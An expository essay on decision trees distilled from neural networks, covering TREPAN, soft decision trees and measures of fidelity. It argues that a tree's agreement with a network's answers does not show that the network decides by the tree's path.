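# Decision trees distilled from neural networks, and whether they show how the networks decide

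## What it means to say that a tree shows how a network decides

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns one of a fixed set of answers. It computes the answer through thousands or millions of small numerical operations, and nobody can read the reason for the answer directly off them. A decision tree reaches its answer through a short list of explicit tests that a person can follow, so since the mid-1990s researchers have trained networks and then built trees that imitate them. The wider practice of turning networks into readable rules is a little older. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces it to a routine that Gallant published at the end of the 1980s.

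People often claim that a network arrived at its answer through the list of tests in the tree distilled from it. This is a separate question from whether the tree imitates the network well, but people easily confuse the two.

### Networks, trees and distillation

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each layer holds many units, and a unit is just a number that the network computes from the numbers in the layer before. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases, a little at a time, until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The first layer works on the raw input, the hidden layers after it work on activations, and the final layer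 produces one score for each class. That score is the class's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network answers "cat".

A neural network's computation does not look like the series of questions in a decision tree. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) explain why the middle layers of a network are hard to understand. One can work out which inputs activate a unit in the first hidden layer, and how a unit in the last hidden layer affects the answer. For a unit in between, neither the causes of its activation nor the effects are in terms a person can understand, and its effect depends on all the other units in its layer. They advise against trying to understand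 a deep network's decisions through its individual units.

A decision tree begins at a root node, which holds a test. The outcome determines which branch the input follows to the next node, and this repeats until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The sequence of decisions from root to leaf is called the path. In a toy example from *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), the tree sorts menu items, and one node tests whether the item has a bun. The path fully explains the tree's answer, because the tree has no other way of producing it. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning about such explanations, accordingly treats the path as the explanation of the tree's prediction. Claiming that the path also explains the network's prediction requires a further step.

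The familiar kind of test looks at a single feature, such as whether income is above some threshold. The other kind compares a weighted sum of many features with a threshold, much as a single unit in a network does. Frosst and Hinton use weighted sums in their trees for handwritten digits, with a weight for every pixel. A person can sometimes see what one of these tests is for. For example, one node that separates 3s from 8s responds to the two places where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. Often, though, a test has no such simple description. Trees can also be very large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with at most 15 tests on any path have about 1,800 internal nodes each, so a person can read one path but hardly the whole tree.

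Distillation is the usual way to get a tree from a network. A second model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained model, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) had the student copy all of the teacher's probabilities, which they call soft targets, and not only its top answer. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) gives an example with four classes, in which the hard target is 0, 1, 0, 0 and the soft target is 10⁻⁶, 0.9, 0.1, 10⁻⁹. From the soft target, the student also learns that the third class was plausible and the fourth was not.

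A student network can learn a surprising amount from these extra numbers. Hinton and colleagues trained one on images of digits that included no 3s. After they raised its bias for the class "3" by an amount tuned on the test set, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in that set.

The student learns the relation between the teacher's inputs and outputs. Hinton and colleagues propose thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from input vectors to output vectors, not tied to any particular form, which is why the student can be a tree. It also means that the training objective contains nothing about how the teacher gets from input to output, so a student that reproduced the mapping by wholly different steps would get a perfect score. A decision tree fitted to a trained network's answers in this way is called a surrogate tree.

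### Replacement, summary and process claim

People use surrogate trees for different purposes, and a tree can serve one of them well and fail at another.

The simplest use of a distilled tree is to replace the network. Frosst and Hinton do this, accepting somewhat lower accuracy in exchange for decisions they can explain. They don't claim that the tree shows how the network works, and they write that it mimics the network's function but "works in a completely different way". A tree used as a replacement should be judged by how well it does the network's task.

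A tree can also summarise the behaviour of a network that stays in use. The verification work just mentioned fits a tree to each agent's neural policy (the function that picks the agent's actions), using 100,000 recorded pairs of situation and action, so that formal proof methods can be applied to something simpler than a network. A summary is wrong where its output differs from the network's on inputs that somebody cares about. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs from some stated distribution on which tree and network agree. Fidelity does not depend on the correct labels, so a good summary repeats the network's mistakes.

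The process claim is the stronger claim that the network reaches its output by making the tree's decisions in the tree's order. If the tree first separates animals from vehicles and then cats from dogs, the network must also compute whether the input is an animal or a vehicle, and its choice between cat and dog must depend on the result. If the network instead scored ten classes side by side and never computed anything that corresponds to "animal", the process claim would be false, even if the tree predicted every one of the network's answers.

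In the older literature on rule extraction, Zhou made a slightly different distinction. He noticed that researchers were grading extracted rules on both fidelity and accuracy, and that the two conflict. When the network gets an input wrong, rules that copy the error lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Zhou argued that the field had mixed up two goals. One is rule extraction *using* neural networks, where the network is only a tool for getting an accurate and readable model, so fidelity is irrelevant. The other is rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims to understand the network, so accuracy is irrelevant.

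Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, applies this distinction to agents that act in an environment and sees no coherent halfway point between the two goals. A tree that outperforms the network helps someone who wants to deploy the tree, but it is bad for someone who wants to understand the network, because it may hide the network's limitations. In his work with colleagues on trees that imitate car-driving policies, the largest trees matched the policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

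Zhou's "using" refers to the replacement use, but his "for" covers both the summary and the process claim. I think much of the later confusion starts with that overlap.

He describes the goal as understanding the "working mechanism" of trained networks, but his key criterion is fidelity, which measures only behaviour. Inferring mechanism from behaviour takes an extra premise. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state it as the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report that the field relies on this assumption when it uses fidelity to test faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning, but they do not defend it. Frosst and Hinton's method depends on the assumption being at least roughly false, since they want a tree that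 gives the network's answers by other means.

A single tree can suit some uses much better than others, as a recent case shows. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to run a simulated power grid with 14 substations. The network relieved overloaded lines by switching equipment between busbars, the shared conductors inside a substation. They then fitted a tree with 100 leaves to the choices the network made when the grid was under stress.

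The tree worked better as a replacement for the network than as a summary of it. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 held-out episodes, against 37 for the network, but chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Even that figure slightly overstates how well the tree summarizes the network, because one leaf, which always gives the same action, covers 89.6% of the samples. If the test states fall into the leaves in similar proportions, a rule that always gave this action would have agreed with the network in at least about two thirds of them.

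The claim that the tree follows the same process as the network looks doubtful. Dmitruka and Freivalds compared the two models by permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when the values of an input variable are shuffled. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. This is only suggestive, because the measure is unreliable when variables are correlated, as they are here, since switching equipment between busbars changes the loads on the lines.

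### Why people want more than a saliency map

Image classifiers are often explained with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affected the answer. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods in computer vision, notes that these maps mark important regions without indicating what concept the model has learned. A highlighted patch may matter because it is a beak or merely because it is bright. Wan and colleagues give an example in which a network labelled one photograph of a water bird an Eared Grebe and another a Horned Grebe. One of the labels was wrong, but the two saliency maps looked almost identical, each with the bird highlighted.

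In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) introduced neural-backed decision trees, which are networks whose final layer runs as a tree over the classes. They complain that when a model misclassifies a dog, a saliency map does not show whether the model confused animals with vehicles or only one breed of dog with another. A path through the tree with a probability at every step seems to show this. For one picture of a cat, their software prints animal 99.47%, chordate 99.20%, carnivore 99.42%, cat 99.86%.

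This is a good argument against ordinary saliency maps, but it proves less than it may seem to. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that a map can be contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?") or can concern a whole group of classes ("why dog?"), though most conventional methods were not designed for such questions. Even without a map or a tree, the network's class probabilities show whether the rivals to "husky" were other dogs or trucks. But they don't show whether the process claim is true, that is, whether the network settled the broad question before the narrow one.

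Wan and colleagues also tested whether people find paths useful. They showed respondents three images and asked which one had been misclassified. When respondents saw saliency maps and class probabilities, 87 of 600 responses were right. When they saw all but the last of the tree's decisions, 237 were right. Guessing would give about 200, so people did only modestly better than chance with the paths, while the maps and probabilities seem to have misled them.

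Even a much better result would not be evidence about how the network decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with it, but they would learn nothing from it about how the model works.

### The process claim as a hypothesis

The process claim is therefore a hypothesis about what happens inside a particular network, and any test of it must be one it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets the same condition for explanations of a model written in ordinary language. It cites earlier work on explanation methods whose output stays the same when someone randomises the model's weights, and such output cannot explain that model.

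Designing a proper test is hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. For a distilled tree, the available evidence includes how often its outputs match the network's, how its builders derived it from the network, and what the network does when an experimenter alters its internal state partway through a computation. Which of these, if any, gives a reason to believe that the network makes the tree's decisions in the tree's order?

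## How agreement between a tree and a network is measured

The simplest evidence about a surrogate tree is its fidelity, which researchers usually report as the percentage of test inputs on which the tree and the network agree. This percentage depends on which inputs they choose, and much of it can come from inputs that both models get right.

### Fidelity, accuracy and stronger kinds of agreement

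Write $N(x)$ for the class the network gives to an input $x$, $T(x)$ for the class the tree gives, and $D$ for the distribution the inputs come from. Fidelity is then

$$F_D(T,N)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[T(x)=N(x)\big]$$

and the usual estimate of it is the share of a set of test inputs on which the two answers match. Work on distilling networks into other networks uses the same quantity under the name top-1 agreement. The subscript matters, because a tree may match a network on 95% of the patients from one hospital and 70% of those from another.

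Accuracy compares the tree with the correct label $y$ instead:

$$A_D(T)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[T(x)=y\big]$$

A tree's agreement with its network can be much higher than its accuracy. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, fitted trees to networks on 25 datasets with two classes each. On the haberman dataset, the tree matched the network on 98.1% of test inputs but was right on only 71.4%, because the network itself was right on 71.3%.

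Fidelity takes account only of the top answer. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tree gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The two models agree. If the network gives 0.51 and 0.49 and the tree gives 0.49 and 0.51, they disagree, although their probabilities are almost the same. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, therefore also use a measure that compares all the probabilities, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence:

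$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the teacher gives to class $j$ on input $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is the student's. The measure is zero when the probabilities are identical. With natural logarithms, the first pair above scores about 0.23 and the second about 0.0008, so the second pair is a much closer match by this measure.

Functional equivalence is stronger than either, since it requires the same output on every possible input. Testing a sample of inputs can disprove it but can't prove it. If a tree disagreed with a network on 1% of inputs, a test on 300 random inputs would still find no disagreement about one time in twenty. Testing every input is rarely feasible. For example, there are about $2\times10^{34}$ possible DNA sequences of just 57 bases. Methods that build a tree from the network's own units can sometimes guarantee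 a perfect match, though Johansson and colleagues warn that the tree may be very complex.

### TREPAN

Researchers still cite TREPAN, an early method for fitting surrogate trees. Craven and Shavlik introduced it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (NIPS 1995). Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), describes it more fully.

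TREPAN treats the network as an oracle that classifies any input on request. It first runs the network on its training examples, and from then on it uses the network's answers in place of the true labels.

An ordinary tree-building algorithm runs short of data as the tree gets deeper, because every split divides the examples among the branches. TREPAN avoids this problem by generating new inputs, called queries, and using the network as an oracle to label them. In the 1995 experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split.

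A query for a node must satisfy every test on the path from the root to that node. Within those constraints, TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from its marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. It estimates this distribution from frequency counts for discrete features and with a smoothed curve for continuous ones.

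Craven works through an example in which feature $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is true half the time. The path to a node requires $x_1>0.4$ and at least one of two conditions, $x_1<0.6$ or $x_2=\text{true}$. Given $x_1>0.4$, the first condition holds with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2. TREPAN picks one of the two to enforce, with probabilities in the same ratio, 2/5 and 3/5. If it picks the second, it sets $x_2$ to true and draws $x_1$ from the range between 0.4 and 1, getting, say, 0.65.

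Drawing features separately ignores how they depend on each other. If height and weight were two of the features, some queries would describe people 190 cm tall who weigh 45 kg, and the network's answers about them would influence the tree. Craven considers this a significant limitation. The thesis version of TREPAN reduces the problem by re-estimating the marginals at lower nodes, using only the training examples that reach them, when a statistical test shows that the distribution there has changed.

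TREPAN doesn't finish one branch before starting the next. It always expands the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the estimated share of those on which tree and network agree. A node that receives 40% of inputs with 95% fidelity scores 0.02. A node that receives only 10% with 60% fidelity scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. Added up over all the leaves, these scores equal the tree's total rate of disagreement with the network, so each step goes to the leaf that contributes most to it.

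The tests at the nodes of a TREPAN tree are m-of-n expressions, which are true when at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} is true if a and c hold, whatever b is. To build a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping $m$ fixed or raising it by one, as long as the test gets better at separating the network's classes. Such a test can replace several ordinary nodes, but it is harder to read than a single condition like "income above 30,000".

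Two rules stop the growth. A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class. In the thesis, the number of inputs needed for this, all with the same answer from the network, is

$$m_L=\frac{z_\alpha^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated share of exceptions, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error, and $z_\alpha$ is the matching point on the normal curve. With both set to 0.05, the values in the 1995 experiments, 52 inputs are enough. So a leaf that counts as settled may still disagree with the network on up to one input in twenty. The other rule is a cap on the size of the tree, which was 15 internal nodes in 1995.

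TREPAN does not use any information from inside the network. Craven and Shavlik present this as a strength, because the method works on any architecture and could even extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which answers by looking up the most similar stored examples. But it also means that TREPAN chooses its tests based only on the network's answers, so it would build the same tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier that gave the same answers.

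### How much of the agreement comes from both models being right

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on datasets for four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients); recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (468 sequences); recognising DNA that codes for proteins (20,000 examples); and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (435 members). The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units.

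Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on held-out test examples. According to Craven's thesis, they did so because the tree has not been fitted to those examples and because the examples come from the real distribution of the data, which TREPAN's invented queries only approximate.

All four tasks have two classes, which makes it possible to work out from the published percentages how often tree and network were wrong together. Let $e_N$ and $e_T$ be the error rates of network and tree, $F$ the fidelity, and $b$ the share of inputs on which both are wrong. With two classes, models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is right:

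$$1-F=(e_N-b)+(e_T-b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{e_N+e_T-(1-F)}{2}$$

The last two columns of the table were calculated with this kind of arithmetic and are not Craven and Shavlik's own results. The first of these columns shows how often the two models would agree if their errors were independent, which is $(1-e_N)(1-e_T)+e_Ne_T$.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement if errors were independent | Network errors the tree shares |
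|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.9% | 13.9 of 15.5 points |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 3.8 of 9.4 points |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 3.5 of 5.9 points |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84.4% | 6.5 of 7.8 points |

The heart tree repeats about nine in ten of its network's mistakes. The promoter tree is the more accurate of the two, but its 85.7% agreement with its network is only about five points higher than independent errors would give. It also correctly classifies more than half of the cases its network gets wrong, so it is a poor description of how that network behaves when it is wrong.

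The limits on the tree were part of the problem. In his thesis, Craven ran the improved version with up to 31 internal nodes and at least 10,000 inputs per decision, and fidelity rose to 89.1% on promoters and 96.0% on heart disease. By the same arithmetic, the promoter tree then shared about 5.6 of the 9.4 points.

Across the 25 datasets of Johansson and colleagues, the networks were right on an average of 80.6% of test inputs, the trees were right on 77.9%, and the two agreed on 88.3%. So both were wrong on about 14.9% of inputs, out of the 19.4% that the networks got wrong. Fidelity ranged from 98.1% on the haberman dataset to 71.5% on a dataset of sonar readings.

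A tree and a network can agree more often than independent errors would predict even if neither was fitted to the other, because some inputs are hard for any model. For example, both will probably misclassify a patient who has a diseased heart but healthy readings. Showing that distillation passed on something particular to this network requires a comparison with a tree that didn't learn from it.

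Craven and Shavlik also trained trees without the network, using the standard algorithm C4.5, but did not report how often these trees agreed with it. Their accuracy still sets an upper limit, because two models can't agree more often than 100% minus the gap between their accuracies. On heart disease, C4.5 reached 71.0% accuracy, so its tree agreed with the network on at most 86.5% of inputs, well below the 94.1% for TREPAN's tree. On promoters, C4.5 reached 84.4%, which puts the limit at 93.8%, so its tree may have agreed with the network as often as TREPAN's did.

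### Controls, and how closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues illustrate the problem with three separately trained models, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. This higher agreement doesn't make the middle model a better distillation of the best one, because the models were trained separately. They propose comparing the real student with a control student, distilled in the same way from a different teacher. If the control agrees with the first teacher about as often as the real student does, the agreement comes from the models being good at the task.

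In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, networks were distilled into other networks. Control students, which had not been trained to copy the teacher, often agreed with it nearly as well as the students that had. I think anyone who reports the fidelity of a surrogate tree should run the same control, which requires only one more network and one more tree.

Fidelity was also lower than one might expect. When a small network for handwritten digits taught another of the same design, using up to about 700,000 additional images, the two agreed on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, the highest agreement was 86%, reached by a student that learned from a group of five networks.

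Students can disagree with their teachers even when they are large enough to match them. In one experiment, a student with the same architecture as its teacher matched it on only 79% of the images used for distillation, and on 83% after nearly seventeen times as much training. When Stanton and colleagues started the student's weights more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's final ones, agreement rose to almost 100%. Weights that matched the teacher therefore existed, but ordinary training didn't find them. This difficulty could affect soft trees, which also learn by gradually adjusting weights, but not TREPAN, which chooses its tests by search.

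More recently, in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's outputs and the other on the correct labels, and varied the amount of training data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data, learning from labels gave 35.4% accuracy, and learning from the teacher added 25.5 points. Students that gained more accuracy also gained more fidelity, though fidelity never reached 100%. Some of that correlation is to be expected, since a student that gets more answers right will agree more with a teacher that is mostly right.

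Lanzillotta and colleagues also compared the students' internal features with the teacher's, using a measure of whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. On images, the distilled students' features came to resemble the teacher's, although the students had seen only its outputs. On text, their features often resembled the teacher's less than those of students trained without a teacher did. If matching outputs doesn't reliably make two networks more alike internally, there is little reason to expect it to do so for a network and a tree.

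Language models can be compared on their written reasoning as well as their answers. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smaller models by up to 10% on average. But in mathematics, they report no significant correlation between how well a student did and how often it agreed with its teacher, and students that did well did not always repeat the teacher's steps. The study compared steps by counting overlapping words and phrases, so a student that took the same steps in different words would score badly. The steps a model writes down also may not be the ones that produce its answer.

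### What a high average can hide

Even a tree with high fidelity can miss the thing that made the network worth imitating. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows this for a surrogate even simpler than a tree, a linear model, and for networks that predict a number instead of a class. Exact matches are rare with numbers, so Eshbaugh measures fidelity with a linearity score. If $f$ is the network and $g$ is the linear model that best fits its outputs,

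$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

This score is the $R^2$ from statistics, with the network's predictions in place of the real data. A score of 1 means the network is effectively a linear model. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve $y=x\sin x$ with some noise. The network fitted the data well, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01, as expected for a function that no straight line fits.

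On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. The network predicted actual costs with an $R^2$ of 0.87, and a linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. The linear surrogate reached only 0.67, despite its high fidelity to the network.

The general point is sound. The network explained an additional 9% of the variance in costs compared with the ordinary linear model, and the surrogate missed 8% of the variance in the network's predictions, so it could have missed most of the network's advantage. It is harder to explain why the surrogate did so much worse than the ordinary linear model. If all the models were fitted and scored on the same data, this could happen only if most of the network's error were a linear function of the inputs, and training normally removes that kind of error first. The figure of 0.67 may therefore partly reflect how the data were split or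 how the surrogate was fitted.

Another test used California house prices, with training data that did not include the highest incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about the same for those incomes as for typical ones. However, its predictions were worse than the network's for typical incomes and better for the highest incomes.

TREPAN's results show a similar pattern. On protein coding, the network was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than C4.5. The TREPAN tree recovered only 1.1 points of that lead, despite a fidelity of 92.4%, which means it disagreed with the network on 7.6% of inputs. On heart disease, the tree recovered 10.8 points of a 13.5-point lead.

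An average also doesn't show where in the tree the disagreements occur. Fidelity can instead be reported separately for each leaf, as the share of inputs reaching that leaf for which the network gives the same answer as the leaf. *ReasonX* uses this definition, and treats its conclusions as applying to the original model only if the tree's fidelity is high enough.

Fidelity can differ widely between leaves of the same tree. Johansson and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a molecule blocks a particular liver enzyme, and fitted a tree to it. One leaf covers molecules with a low value of LogP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. The tree predicts "no inhibition" for these molecules, with an estimated fidelity between 96% and 100%. At another leaf the estimate is between 45% and 66%, so the path to that leaf gives almost no information about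 the network's prediction.

Such estimates need data that was not used to fit the tree. When Johansson and colleagues based them on the training examples in each leaf, the estimates were six percentage points too high on average, and 19 points too high for the sonar readings. The researchers had set aside a third of the training data to correct the estimates, and the correction reduced the average error to less than one point.

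## Soft decision trees trained to imitate a network

TREPAN builds a tree by searching for one test at a time. Frosst and Hinton instead choose the size of the tree first and then adjust all of its weights together by gradient descent, the same method that trains networks. Gradient descent only works if a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. Soft trees meet this condition because every node sends the input down both branches, with a probability for each that changes smoothly with the weights. In a hard tree, moving a threshold slightly either has no effect on an input or sends it down the other branch.

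### From an input to an answer

An inner node $i$ has a weight for each input feature, collected in a vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, and a bias $b_i$. The probability that an input $\mathbf{x}$ goes right at this node is

$$p_i(\mathbf{x})=\sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i+b_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Frosst and Hinton added the multiplier $\beta$, the inverse temperature, to avoid very soft decisions. A larger $\beta$ pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. They call $\mathbf{w}_i$ a filter, which can be displayed as a picture when the inputs are images.

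Each leaf $\ell$ holds a probability $Q_k^\ell$ for every class $k$. Training sets these probabilities, which are then the same for every input. For this reason, Frosst and Hinton nickname their model, which descends from the older hierarchical mixture of experts, a mixture of "bigots". An input affects the answer only through the probability of reaching each leaf. This path probability, $P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$, is the product of the branch probabilities from the root to the leaf.

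The tree's prediction can be either the distribution at the leaf with the highest path probability or the average of all the leaves' distributions, weighted by their path probabilities.

A made-up tree of depth 2 separates 3s from 8s using two features, which have the values 1 and 2 for a particular input. The root has weights 0.8 and −0.2 and no bias, so its weighted sum is 0.4. With $\beta=1$, the input goes right with probability 0.60. The left node below the root has weights 1 and −2 and no bias, which gives a sum of −3 and a probability of 0.05 of going right. The right node has weights 0.5 and 0.1 and a bias of −0.5, which gives a sum of 0.2 and a probability of 0.55 of going right.

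| Route to the leaf | Leaf's probability for "3" | Path probability, β = 1 | Path probability, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| left, right | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| right, left | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| right, right | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

With $\beta=1$, choosing the most probable leaf selects the first one, which gives "3". Averaging over all the leaves gives "3" a probability of only 0.46, so the answer is "8". Following the likelier branch at each node leads right twice and also gives "8". With $\beta=5$, all three procedures give "8".

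Frosst and Hinton found that averaging was marginally more accurate, but explaining the average requires the filters at every node of the tree. They therefore use the most probable leaf, and explain its prediction by the filters on its path and the direction taken at each one. The example shows a weakness in this explanation. With $\beta=1$, the path to the most probable leaf goes left at the root, although going right is more probable there. Explaining why that leaf is the most probable requires comparing it with the others, which involves filters that are not on its path.

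### The loss and the balance penalty

Frosst and Hinton print the loss for one training example as

$$L(\mathbf{x})=-\log\Big(\sum_{\ell}P^\ell(\mathbf{x})\sum_k T_k\log Q_k^\ell\Big)$$

where $T_k$ is the target probability of class $k$. This can't be right. Every $Q_k^\ell$ is below 1, so its logarithm is negative. The whole bracket is then negative too, and a negative number has no real logarithm. If the target in the example above were 0.9 for "8" and 0.1 for "3", the formula would require the logarithm of −0.81.

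The sentence that introduces the formula describes a loss that does make sense: the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by the path probability. This is the same expression without the outer logarithm, and it comes to 0.81 in the example:

$$L(\mathbf{x})=-\sum_{\ell}P^\ell(\mathbf{x})\sum_k T_k\log Q_k^\ell$$

Some implementations combine the leaves before comparing anything with the target. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, gives each leaf a vector of logits $\mathbf{a}^\ell$, adds these vectors up in proportion to the path probabilities, and applies the ordinary cross-entropy to the result:

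$$L(\mathbf{x})=-\sum_k T_k\log \hat p_k,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{p}}=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_\ell P^\ell(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a}^\ell\Big)$$

The difference matters when reading a single path. Under the leaf-by-leaf loss, each leaf an input is likely to reach has to be close to the target on its own. If the leaves are combined before the loss is computed, their errors can cancel, so the tree can give a good answer even when no single leaf does.

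Training can also stall. When a node sends nearly all its inputs to one side, its sigmoid is almost flat, and gradient descent has little to work with. Frosst and Hinton therefore add a penalty for uneven splits. They first compute $r_i$, the average probability of going right at node $i$ over the training inputs $\mathbf{x}_n$. Each input's weight $v_{in}$ in this average is proportional to its probability $P^i(\mathbf{x}_n)$ of reaching the node. The penalty $C$ grows as $r_i$ moves away from one half:

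$$r_i=\sum_n v_{in}\,p_i(\mathbf{x}_n),\qquad v_{in}=\frac{P^i(\mathbf{x}_n)}{\sum_m P^i(\mathbf{x}_m)},\qquad C=-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\log\big[r_i(1-r_i)\big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, a node that splits its inputs evenly adds 0.69 to $C$, and a node that sends 99% of them one way adds 2.31.

Equal splits make less sense deeper in the tree, where a node may have only two classes left to separate, one much more common than the other. The trees were more accurate when the penalty's strength halved with each level, as $2^{-d}$ at depth $d$. Deep nodes also receive few examples from each training batch, which makes $r_i$ a noisy estimate. Frosst and Hinton therefore use a running average over past batches, with a longer window for deeper nodes.

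The penalty raised accuracy, but it also influences the tree's first splits. Because it is strongest at the root, it favours a first split that divides the data about equally. The penalty is there because soft trees are hard to train, and it has nothing to do with the network they imitate. The root's split therefore partly reflects the penalty, which makes it an unreliable guide to the network's first decision.

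### Accuracy, and what it implies about fidelity

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), numerical descriptions of capital letters (Letter), and positions from the board game Connect 4, where the task is to predict the game's outcome. They trained the distilled MNIST tree on targets that combined the true labels with the network's predictions.

| Dataset | Depth of tree | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
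|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation improved the soft tree's accuracy every time. On MNIST, it closed about half of the gap between the tree and its teacher, a network with two convolutional layers. On Letter, where the teacher was a group of networks, it closed only about a sixth of the gap. Soft trees overfit with fewer parameters than networks do, because each lower node is trained on only a small fraction of the data. The teacher's probabilities give those nodes more information per example.

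These figures are all accuracies. Frosst and Hinton report no fidelity, but the accuracies set limits on it. On Letter, the teacher's accuracy was 14.9 percentage points higher than the tree's, so the path through the tree led to a different answer from the teacher's on at least 14.9% of inputs, or more than one in seven. Both were right on at least 76.9% of inputs, so they agreed on at least that many.

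By the same reasoning, the distilled tree's fidelity on MNIST is between 95.97% and 97.55%. The tree trained only on labels can't have agreed with the network on more than 95.24% of inputs, so the distilled tree matched the network more closely. However, this follows from its higher accuracy alone, since any tree with an accuracy of 96.76% would have agreed with the network on at least 95.97% of inputs, whether or not it had learned from the network.

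### A tree that works differently on purpose

Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity figures, which is consistent with their aim of replacing the network with the tree. They write, "At test time, we use the decision tree as our model".

They also explain why they think the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. A network relies on hierarchical features, which each layer computes from those in the layer before, while the tree relies on hierarchical decisions. Every node in the tree, however deep, applies its filter directly to the raw input, and the earlier decisions only determine how much that node counts.

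A reader who presents the tree's path as the network's route to its answer is adding a claim about how the network works. Frosst and Hinton didn't look inside their networks to confirm that the networks and trees work differently. But nothing in their method would make the two work alike, and they present the difference as an advantage.

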